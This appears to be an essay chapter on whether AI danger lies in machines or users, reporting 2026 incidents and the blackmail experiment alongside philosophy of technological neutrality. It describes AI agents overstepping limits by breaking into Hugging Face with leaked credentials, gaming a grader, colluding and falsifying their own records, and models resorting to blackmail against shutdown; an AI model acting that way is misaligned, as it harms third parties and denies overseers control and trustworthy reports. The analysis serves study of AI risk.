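Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, take the argument furthest. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that because developers train AI systems by rewarding success, and a system that keeps trying succeeds more often, training produces systems that behave as though they want things. Those wants will only loosely match what the trainers rewarded, just as evolution selected humans for passing on their genes and humans still invented contraception. In their view, a superintelligence with strange aims would not need people, and would kill them as a side effect of using the energy and materials they live on.

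They compare controlling such a system with running a nuclear reactor, and use the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl to describe four difficulties. The process runs faster than its operators can react, it amplifies itself, the margin for error is narrow, and complications make the machine behave in ways the operators don't expect. At Chernobyl, the emergency shutdown briefly strengthened the reaction because of the design of the control rods.

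The physics shows how narrow the margin is. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others, and the reaction is steady if each generation of neutrons is as large as the last. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 arrive late, some of them by many seconds. While the reaction depends on these, a generation lasts about a tenth of a second on average. If each is 0.1% larger than the one before, the power grows in one second by a factor of:

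1.001¹⁰ ≈ 1.01

The operators have time to respond to a rise of 1% a second. But if the reaction no longer needs the late neutrons, a generation may last only a ten-thousandth of a second. The same growth of 0.1% per generation would then multiply the power in one second, unless something stopped it first, by:

1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22,000

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI has all four difficulties in a worse form, since a reactor's designers at least know where the margin is. They add two more difficulties from other fields. Engineers can't repair a space probe by hand after launch, and in computer security an opponent searches for the one case the designers overlooked. They conclude that governments should stop the development of more capable AI everywhere, by force if necessary.

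The comparison with reactors is good evidence that the problem is hard, but it doesn't establish that failure is nearly certain. People did learn to run reactors fairly safely. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that they learned from accidents that most of the world survived, and that people would get no second attempt with a superintelligence. Their argument therefore depends on two claims that we can't test on reactors: that an AI whose aims only loosely matched its makers' would be fatal instead of merely troublesome, and that nobody could correct the first serious failure in time.

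### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute both claims in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI will change the world over decades, through institutions that adapt to it, and that people can remain in control of it. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

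They distinguish between what an AI system can do and the power it has. A company decides which accounts an agent can use and how much money it can spend. Companies also adopt new technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. An agent will have to prove itself on less important work before anyone lets it run something important, and a system that followed orders in a dangerously literal way would fail at that earlier work first.

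Control also doesn't require an AI that always has the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor point to methods already used in industry and computer security, such as giving a system only the access it needs, monitoring it, and cutting it off automatically if it does something unusual. They expect much of people's future work to consist of supervising AI. They consider catastrophe from an AI's own misdirected aims a speculative risk. They want governments to help society withstand many kinds of failure, and warn that restricting AI to a few companies would make society more fragile.

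The two pairs disagree mainly about how an AI would gain power. Narayanan and Kapoor think people have to grant it, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable system to take it. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents took some power without being granted it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. METR, which tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, another safety group, sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days. Their findings are in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one of two detailed accounts of the break-in. The other is OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

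From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of 898 hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without open internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters that stop its public products from helping hackers. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

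Some of the exercises were impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents later discussed with each other. On 8 July an agent with an impossible exercise found a way to leave a note where other agents would see it, and asked for ideas. Within hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. About 1,200 eventually took part and sent over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, appointed coordinators and set rules for objecting to each other's plans.

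On 10 July an agent found working login details for Hugging Face exposed on the internet, and shared them. The next day the agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 joined the attack. In under 13 hours they went from running commands in one small part of the system to having administrator-level access in several. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, read some internal data and copied four private collections of code. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reported that they also used four accounts on other public services. In all, they took some 17,600 hostile actions.

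Early on 12 July most of the leading agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process ended the agents' runs, so nobody knows how far they would have gone. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI says the break-in lasted three days, from 11 to 13 July, while Hugging Face counted five days of hostile activity.

### What the agents seemed to want

The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours of meeting, they had worked out how to produce the secret code that counted as a correct answer to any exercise. But they had read about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated marker would study the record of their work and reject any answer they had reached by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this marker worked. OpenAI was not using such a marker, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the codes.

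The investigators could follow this because the models write out their reasoning as they work. They had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Agents could have more than one reason. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the marker or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 as seeking shared equipment or login details, and 21 as seeking to help the other agents. OpenAI's account puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions. Both accounts can explain the attack without assuming that the agents had a lasting goal beyond the exercises.

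The agents' interest in equipment and login details is close to what Omohundro predicted, but their attitude to their own survival is not. Several tried experiments that were likely to end their own runs, in order to learn something useful to the others, and one coordinator asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath". Many of the volunteers had little time left or thought their chances were already spoiled, so the sacrifice was smaller than it sounds. Still, an agent that values the group's success has less reason to protect itself, which makes a group of such agents harder to discourage.

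Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined the attack. One wrote in its reasoning, "Task impossible, peers doing it." The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that did so.

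About 7% of the agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The examples found were small trials, apparently meant to fool the automated marker and not OpenAI's staff. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler cases. There were some 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them. It made mistakes that took them some time to catch.

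### Missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. Agents in training began leaving each other notes in May, and one team at OpenAI had noticed by the end of that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed a shared service. Investigators found the next day that agents had taken control of it, so they took it offline and fixed the weakness, and the tests resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand at the time what the messages between agents meant.

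Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) records that it reported the matter to the police. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alarm went off because agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own research computers, and the next day the company realised that its agents had been the intruders at Hugging Face. By 25 July it had stopped all work on the research model.

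OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and the automatic grading rewarded it. Such cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding system both became more common as training went on. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer they worked on a hard exercise.

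Parts of this account support Narayanan and Kapoor. The monitoring worked, but people misjudged its results. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks surrounding systems during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for its products. But the filter of gradual adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe did nothing here, because the agents did the harm before anyone had adopted them, and nobody had granted them access to Hugging Face. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. But OpenAI regained control, so the attack was not a loss of control in the strict sense that Bengio and colleagues use.

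### Other losses of control in 2026

Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases, and in September it reported on four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet connection, but a contractor's setup had left one open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public site for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

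Anthropic first described these as operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It changed its view after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 case with altered evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

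These cases also give reason not to take a model's written reasoning as proof of what drives it. The company found no sign in any of them of a goal beyond the assigned exercise, cooperation between agents, or attempts to escape oversight.

The British government's AI Security Institute had deliberately left internet access on for its own test of Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). California, which is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, says the company has admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing. That count is one litigant's claim, and it is of limited use unless we know how many cases involved a break-in and how many a forbidden web page.

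Failures also happened during tests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, or bypassed a restriction to reach paid data. One model also ran commands on someone else's server. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

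In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions, which ruled out logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The Associated Press journalist Mae Anderson dates the tip to 18 July in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). Anthropic disclosed it in October; the police had treated it as spam. The incident can be explained without a theory of instrumental goals, because the model did roughly what it was told and its instructions had a gap.

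### An experiment with blackmail

None of these incidents shows an AI system acting against its own operators to save itself. The best-known evidence of such behavior comes from a staged experiment, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They tested 16 models from several companies, each as an email assistant at a fictional firm, and usually gave them the goal of promoting American industry.

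The assistant could read the firm's email and send its own. One message showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to shut the assistant down at five o'clock that afternoon and replace it with a system that had a different goal. Others showed that he was having an affair. The researchers never suggested blackmail. They ran the scenario 100 times with each model and counted how often the model threatened to expose the affair.

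| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The researchers then varied the story to find the cause. Some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement by a system with the same goal, and some leaked secrets when their goal conflicted with the firm's but they faced no threat of replacement. Without either a threat or a conflict, the harmful behaviour disappeared. Explicit instructions not to endanger people or exploit their private lives made it much rarer but didn't end it. In a more extreme version, Johnson was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and most of the models were willing to cancel the call for help.

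This fits the argument from instrumental goals well, because the models treated the shutdown as an obstacle to a goal. But the story left them few other ways to keep working, and it made the one piece of compromising information easy to find. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged this, and knew of no such case in real use. When they asked Claude Opus 4 whether it thought the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said yes and in 6.5% of those where it said no. The model may have been more dangerous when it took the situation seriously. Or it may have been playing the role the story seemed to call for, and made its statement about whether the situation was real as part of that role.

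### Objections and later models

Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at the AI Security Institute, criticised this kind of research in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers hoped to find language, relied on striking anecdotes, and read human meaning into gestures that had simpler explanations. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in many studies of scheming AI, including contrived situations, missing control conditions, and words such as "wants" and "pretends" that assume what the study is meant to show.

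*Agentic Misalignment* varied both the threat and the conflict, so the complaint about controls applies to it less than to most studies. Its language is more open to criticism. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages from it, including a claim that the models "independently and intentionally choose harmful actions". The rates in the table do not depend on that wording, but they were measured in one fictional scenario, and nobody knows how often an assistant in real use would face a similar situation.

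Later models have made the experiment harder to interpret. When Anthropic tried related scenarios on Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2025, the model often wrote that it was probably being tested, and the company withheld the full results because it didn't trust them. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic has since traced the blackmail to internet writing that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and says that newer models no longer do it. If that is right, the models had learned a character from fiction rather than working out for themselves that survival was useful. That would be good news for developers, who can change a character by training, though the blackmail would be little different for Johnson.

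Passing the blackmail test is also limited evidence of safety. A model that never resorts to blackmail in 100 runs could still do so in up to about 3% of cases, since a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing every run (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The model may also have learned to recognise this particular scenario. A 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog tested for different failures and found agents that altered records, hid a change to a program or acted to protect another model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview probably had no dangerous lasting goals but was sometimes willing to misbehave to complete a task. The incidents of 2026 fit that description better than they fit the blackmail scenario.

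### Accident, misuse or neither

From inside OpenAI, the Hugging Face attack looks like an industrial accident. Nobody intended it, and it grew out of useful work. Impossible exercises, training that rewarded cheating, a shared service and a misread alarm combined in a way Perrow would have recognised. The staff who investigated the 27 June alarm knew that agents were exchanging messages, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand this before the tests resumed, much as the lesson of Davis-Besse never reached Three Mile Island. Industrial remedies also apply. Anthropic's break-ins would not have happened if somebody had checked that the internet was disconnected, and OpenAI could have removed the impossible exercises, which is inherent safety in Kletz's sense.

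Hugging Face, by contrast, experienced a burglary. The intruders used stolen login details, adapted when something blocked them and disguised some of what they were doing. Equipment failure rates are as little help here as they were at Ypres. Suppose a barrier stops 999 attempts out of 1,000. A fault that tests it once will almost certainly not get through, but if an intruder can make 1,000 separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

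1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Hugging Face therefore needed the same defences it would need against criminals. But threats of punishment, which deter some criminals, had nobody to deter, because no person had chosen the target and the agents showed little concern for their own survival.

Other features have no good parallel in plants or weapons. The model read about its own safety test and changed its behaviour to suit what it had read. Separate copies, which OpenAI had counted on to work in isolation, pooled their discoveries, so hundreds could use a weakness that one had found. Some of them falsified the records that an accident investigator would normally rely on. On 19 July, a different OpenAI model that had taken no part in the original attack found keys and code the earlier agents had left behind and used them to get back into the company's systems. A plant's owner can usually end an accident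 by shutting the plant down, but OpenAI also had to find out what its agents had left behind that later agents could use.

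## Does the danger lie in the machine or in the people who use it?

Long before AI agents existed, people argued about whether a machine can be dangerous in itself or only does what people want. In 1960, two pioneers of computing disagreed about this in the journal *Science*.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. He pointed to an IBM draughts program that used records of past games to adjust how much weight it gave to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

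Wiener worried more about speed than about malice. People may eventually understand any machine they build, but this doesn't help if the machine has already acted. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also thought learning machines might one day decide when to launch missiles. They would have to learn from war games, since real nuclear wars would kill everyone before providing enough examples. If the scoring of the games didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might achieve a winning score in a way that destroyed the country. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they can't stop in time had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

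Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the draughts program, replied that September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argues that, apart from the occasional malfunction, a machine puts out only what people have put in. Its apparent intentions, he says, are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper story reporting that IBM's experts saw no threat from electronic brains.

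Two decades later, Samuel (1981) still considered Wiener's fears largely unjustified. In a draft he complained that people who shared them were "flaying the computer for man's failings". He preferred a paper from the early 1950s in which Wiener himself had traced the danger of machines to human stupidity.

The two men disagreed less than their tone suggests. Wiener's bottle factory has no will either, and it does exactly what its owner asked. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" also cover a lot of what people now fear. OpenAI wanted its agents to pass a test, and they broke into Hugging Face as a step towards passing it. Samuel could rightly say that the purpose was human, and Wiener could rightly say that nobody wanted the agents to pursue it that way. Samuel's claim that machines follow rules their programmers specified has dated, since nobody writes the rules of a modern model.

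### Pitt's argument for neutrality

Samuel was defending computers, but people have made the same defence of technology in general. Sybren Heyndels (2023) gives several examples in *Technology and Neutrality*. The linguist Noam Chomsky compared technology to a hammer, which is as good for building a house as for crushing somebody's skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry observed that engineers invented GPS to launch nuclear missiles and it now helps deliver pizzas. The best-known version is the slogan of the American National Rifle Association, "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." *On Guns and other Devices* contrasts the slogan with the view that a society in which guns circulate freely differs from one that controls them strictly.

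Few philosophers have defended the value-neutrality thesis in detail. The main exception is Joseph Pitt, in a 2014 paper named after the slogan. Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, sets out Pitt's argument like this:

- If an artefact contains values in more than a trivial sense, people must be able to identify them by observing the artefact.
- People can't identify values by observing an artefact.
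- Therefore artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt supports the claim about observation with the example of a motorway bridge. The blueprint gives the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and it would be arbitrary to call one of these numbers a value and not the other. The finished bridge is made of bricks and stones, and nobody can say what colour its values are or how much they weigh. Different people also see different values in the same object. A university president may see a football stadium as a sign of prestige, while a player sees it as a step towards a professional career.

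Technology contains values in the trivial sense that people make choices when they design things. An engineer who picks a cheaper way of casting a concrete ceiling has weighed cost against safety, and the ceiling reflects that choice. But Pitt thinks this tells us nothing special about technology, because every human decision involves values in this way. He also suspects that people who find values in machines are looking for something to blame other than themselves.

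### Bridges, benches and guns

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Langdon Winner accepted that scholars should study the society that produced a machine, but thought that those who studied only the society would miss what the machine itself does. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses had bridges on Long Island built too low for buses to pass under, which kept black people, who often depended on buses, away from the beaches. Historians have since disputed the story. Winner's other example, the atomic bomb, does not depend on anybody's prejudice. A bomb is so deadly that whoever owns it needs a rigid chain of command to control it, even if nobody ever sets it off. An open-weight AI model is almost the opposite case, since its developer can't impose a chain of command on the people who download it.

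The French philosopher Bruno Latour thought both sides of the gun debate were wrong to treat the person and the gun as separate things with fixed characters. He said that holding a gun changes both the person and the gun, a line that Alan Reid takes up in a book on guns. Somebody who only meant to frighten a neighbour may end up shooting him because the gun was there. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek similarly attributes the agency behind a shooting to the gun and gunman together.

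Miller is sympathetic but doubts that this will convince anyone whose experience is different. He carried an M-16 rifle for about three years in a non-combat military role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and knew that he would sooner or later pull the trigger. But part of Latour's point doesn't depend on how carrying a gun feels, because a quarrel can end in more ways when one of the people has a gun.

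Miller's own reply to Pitt is that values need not be easy to see, since some work best when nobody notices them. For example, bars that divide a city bench into separate seats stop homeless people from sleeping there, and most passers-by never wonder why the bars are there. Miller also thinks investigators can often identify such values. He proposes a test with three conditions: the artefact's function carries a value, the artefact needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The furnaces at the Nazi death camps meet these conditions, because they had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and didn't keep the ashes of different people apart.

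Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that objects outlast the decisions behind them. The builders of the New York subway gave little thought to wheelchairs. People may change their minds in a year, but the staircases remain, and the city can't make the subway accessible now without digging up much of it.

An app that only turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes embodies a value by Miller's test, but a general-purpose AI model mostly doesn't, because nearly everything that makes it useful to a criminal has another justification. A model's weights last as long as a staircase if people keep copies, but a developer can retrain the next version in weeks, so bad choices may be easier to undo in AI than in buildings.

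### What the neutrality thesis claims

Heyndels thinks that Pitt is wrong but that Miller's replies don't show it. The bench is not a counterexample, because values that are hard to notice may still be identifiable, and somebody did work out what the bars were for. Miller also points out that a danger sign expresses concern for safety, but Pitt can answer that the metal has no such concern and that only the people reading the sign supply the meaning.

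Heyndels attacks the assumption that an artefact is just a physical object. A full physical description of a car would give the mass and position of every part, but you couldn't work out from it that the car had broken down unless you also knew what the car was for. Historians, anthropologists and engineers regularly find out what things are for by gathering evidence, so functions can be observed in the ordinary scientific sense. Heyndels sees nothing mysterious in saying that a thing embodies a bad value if somebody made it for a bad purpose and people mostly use it for that purpose.

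Functions can also change or go unnoticed. Alfred Nobel probably didn't intend dynamite for killing people, but others have used it for that. Heyndels also discusses a 2009 controversy over an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. The camera can treat people unfairly without anyone intending it, and its makers may still be at fault for not checking.

Pitt's most useful contribution is to make clear how much the thesis claims. He says that no artefact can embody a value, not just that most are neutral, so one good counterexample is enough to refute him. But that counterexample would show very little about other artefacts. Somebody who thinks a death camp furnace embodies evil can still think that a hammer is neutral, and has to examine an AI system separately.

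The dispute also matters less to safety than the slogan suggests, because a thing doesn't need values to be hazardous. Chlorine has none, but it killed nine people at Graniteville. Even if Pitt were right about every artefact, a waterworks would still need a strong tank for its chlorine. The thesis does matter to the people who make things. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, excused himself after the war by saying that he had dealt only with technical matters, and later admitted exploiting technicians who thought the same way. Pitt fears that people will blame machines for what they do themselves, but as Miller points out, arms dealers can also use the claim that technology is neutral to avoid blame for what they sell.

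### Cause, blame and remedy

"People kill people" mixes up three questions that can have different answers: what caused a death, who is to blame for it, and what would best prevent the next one. In 1982 seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, because somebody had put cyanide in the capsules. The poisoner was to blame, but the deaths also happened because anybody could pull the capsules apart and refill them, and could open the bottles in a shop without leaving a trace. The remedy was mainly sealed packaging. Changing the packaging didn't make the poisoner any less to blame, and it protected people even though no court has ever convicted anyone of the murders.

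People often try to settle the question of cause by asking how much of the harm is due to the machine and how much to the user. An invented example shows why there may be no answer. Suppose that a machine can be safe or dangerous, that its user can be benign or malicious, and that the harm, in thousands of dollars, is:

| | Benign user | Malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| Safe machine | 0 | 1 |
| Dangerous machine | 1 | 50 |

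The dangerous machine does 1 unit of harm in good hands, and the malicious user does 1 unit with a safe machine. When they come together, these account for only 2 of the 50 units:

50 − 1 − 1 = 48

The other 48 units, or 96% of the harm, occur only when the machine is dangerous and the user is malicious. Replacing the malicious user with a benign one would prevent 49 units of harm, and so would replacing the dangerous machine with a safe one. If the user and the machine are each blamed for 49 units, their shares add up to 98, nearly twice the harm that occurred. Dividing the blame between them is like asking how much of a field's area is due to its length and how much to its width.

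We can still divide the total harm by averaging what the machine and the user each contribute in the two possible orders. The machine contributes 1 if we add it first and 49 if we add it after the user, so its average is 25, and so is the user's. That may be a fair way to split a bill, but it doesn't show that each did half of the harm. The division would be easy if the two together did only 2 units of harm, because each would contribute 1 in either order. In these terms, uplift is the difference between the two rows for one type of user.

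Even a complete table doesn't tell us what to do, because that depends on how many people of each kind there are. Suppose 1,000 people use the dangerous machine and two of them are malicious:

998 × 1 + 2 × 50 = 1,098

Making the machine safe would reduce the harm to 2 units, while shutting out the malicious users would reduce it only to 998. If instead the dangerous machine did no harm when benign people used it, the total would be 100, all of it caused by the two malicious users. Shutting them out would then remove all the harm and leave the other 998 people with a machine that works as before. Making the machine safe would still leave 2 units of harm, and if that also made it less useful, everybody would have a worse machine.

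A company can block users only if it can identify them and controls access to the model. It can't block users of an open-weight model, so it has to make the model itself safer before release or rely on defences elsewhere.

### Is safety a property of a model?

The hammer is still a popular comparison for AI. *when guardrails go wrong*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that there is only so much anybody can do to make a tool like a hammer safe, and that the harm depends more on how people use it than on how somebody made it. (Even a hammer can hurt a careful user if the head flies off.)

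Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), computer scientists who call AI a normal technology, make a more careful version of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that one usually can't tell whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks somebody into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only remind an employee of an urgent deadline, while the harmful content is on the linked web page, which the model never sees. To be sure of preventing phishing emails, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write any emails.

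They find the same pattern with biological weapons and propaganda. Most questions that someone making a biological weapon would ask are ordinary questions about biology. A model that refused to write anything false could still help a propagandist, who could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. They cite research on social media which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false posts did.

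Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, where the attack happens. Email scanners and lists of dangerous links work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review the hundreds of requests an account has made, which is easier than judging each one as it arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor would still have experts attack models before release, but mainly to warn others what criminals will soon be able to do. They would give this work to outsiders, because a developer that discovers its model is good at hacking may be unable to fix the problem and would have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

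Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for material that is bad whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse. Critics replied that safety is a property of the model in the sense that changing the model is sometimes the best remedy. They added that in other cases it is better to change the surrounding software or how people use the model, and that nobody can rule out any of these remedies in advance. The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, since both accept that training models to refuse has some use but isn't enough.

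There is evidence for both. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share the same weights but carry different risks because their safeguards differ, so the weights alone don't determine how safe a product is. On the other hand, when researchers tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions in July 2026, those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while the researchers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Developers can therefore do a good deal to reduce the danger, though their safeguards include filters around the model as well as its training.

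Changes to the model itself matter most when it has no external safeguards. Filtering an open-weight model's training data, as in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, is one of the few measures that remain in every downloaded copy. *Position* (2026) distinguishes controls on the training data, on what the model learns from it, and on the model's inputs, outputs and actions during use. It recommends combining these controls because they tend to fail in different ways.

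### The robot in the care home

Safety engineers have long held that a machine's danger depends on its setting. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it must limit the force it uses when it touches them. In the factory the people most at risk are the maintenance staff, and the main precaution is a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach and switch it back on from a safe distance. Because the risks and precautions differ, no single figure for the robot's safety would cover both settings.

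McDermid and colleagues call this kind of work "downstream" safety, and the testing of general-purpose models before anyone has settled on a use "upstream" safety. They are sceptical about judging a component without knowing its setting. One of them advised on an electric motor for cars, which a manufacturer might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle or in some combination. Analysing every possible arrangement proved harder than analysing one actual car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

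They apply the same reasoning to the abilities that AI companies watch for. Google DeepMind, for example, tests whether its models could acquire resources to run more copies of themselves. A traditional safety engineer would not yet call this ability a hazard, because a model might use it to attack a power grid, look for early signs of cancer or make pictures of cats.

Upstream tests are still useful. If a motor has a flaw that makes it catch fire in any car, its maker should find the flaw before selling it. But a good upstream result doesn't automatically carry over to a particular use, so the firm that puts a model into a hospital has to do its own analysis. McDermid and colleagues want the two groups to borrow from each other. They suggest, for example, that AI developers look for common-mode failures in their safeguards, such as several filters that all miss the same disguised request.

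### Harm without a malicious user

Agents weaken two assumptions behind most arguments about models and misuse, that the person has bad intentions and that the machine has too little information to stop them. An agent that writes a phishing email, builds the web page behind it and collects the stolen passwords has information about every step of the crime, so its developer can reasonably expect it to refuse. A criminal can still split the work among several agents or lie about its purpose, as hackers did when they told Claude they were testing their clients' defences.

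No malicious user was involved in the break-ins of 2026. Pitt's version of the slogan requires somebody who decides to use the machine for "that act", and nobody decided to attack Hugging Face. A defender of neutrality can correctly reply that people trained the agents, gave them impossible exercises and left them running. But that reply shifts attention from the users to the developer, who can change the machine. The usual advice, to leave the tool alone and punish whoever misuses it, therefore no longer follows.

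The break-ins also weaken the argument that models misbehave because they lack context. Many of the OpenAI agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Missing context can't explain that, so giving such a model more context isn't enough to make it behave well.

The tests suggest that safety depends on both the model and the setting in which people run it. In Anthropic's simulated break-in, newer models took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5. OpenAI's tests with the instructions and software it uses for its products showed that changing the setting can make a difference too. One can't compare the sizes of the two effects, because the companies measured different behaviour in different models. In the table's terms, the harm from a dangerous machine in benign hands may be much more than 1, and how much more depends on the setting.

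### Tool or agent

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI is an agent, not a tool, because it can make decisions and produce ideas by itself, whereas a bomb can't choose its target. The comparison with tools is old. In U.S. News & World Report's interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener warned that computers might get the upper hand. The interview appeared beside a reminder that people don't ban knives just because they can kill.

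People who call AI a tool reply that its only purposes are those its makers and users give it, and that calling it an agent makes it too easy for companies to avoid responsibility. This is Samuel's argument again, and the dispute lasts partly because "agent" has two meanings. In computing, an agent is a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal, as many AI systems now plainly do. In moral philosophy, an agent is somebody who can understand reasons and answer for what they do, and it is much less clear that any AI system qualifies.

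A guard dog decides whom to bite, which no hammer does, but we still hold the owner who left the gate open responsible, not the dog. Harari is right that a machine that chooses its own steps needs different precautions from a knife, but his critics are also right that this doesn't excuse its makers. Heyndels similarly keeps responsibility with people, while allowing that humans might one day create something that belongs in the moral community.

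### Counting causes

Some researchers have tried to count how often the danger comes from people and how often from AI. The AI Risk Repository, a database that a team at MIT published in 2024, collects descriptions of risks from other documents. For each risk, coders record whether the document presents it as due to a human or to an AI system, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The first edition contained 777 risks from 43 documents:

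| Cause | Share of risks |
|---|---|
| AI system | 51% |
| Human | 34% |
| Other or unclear | 15% |

Later editions contain more than twice as many risks, but the percentages in the table still measure what people have written about, not how often it happens. Each risk counts once, whether it has ruined thousands of lives or never occurred.
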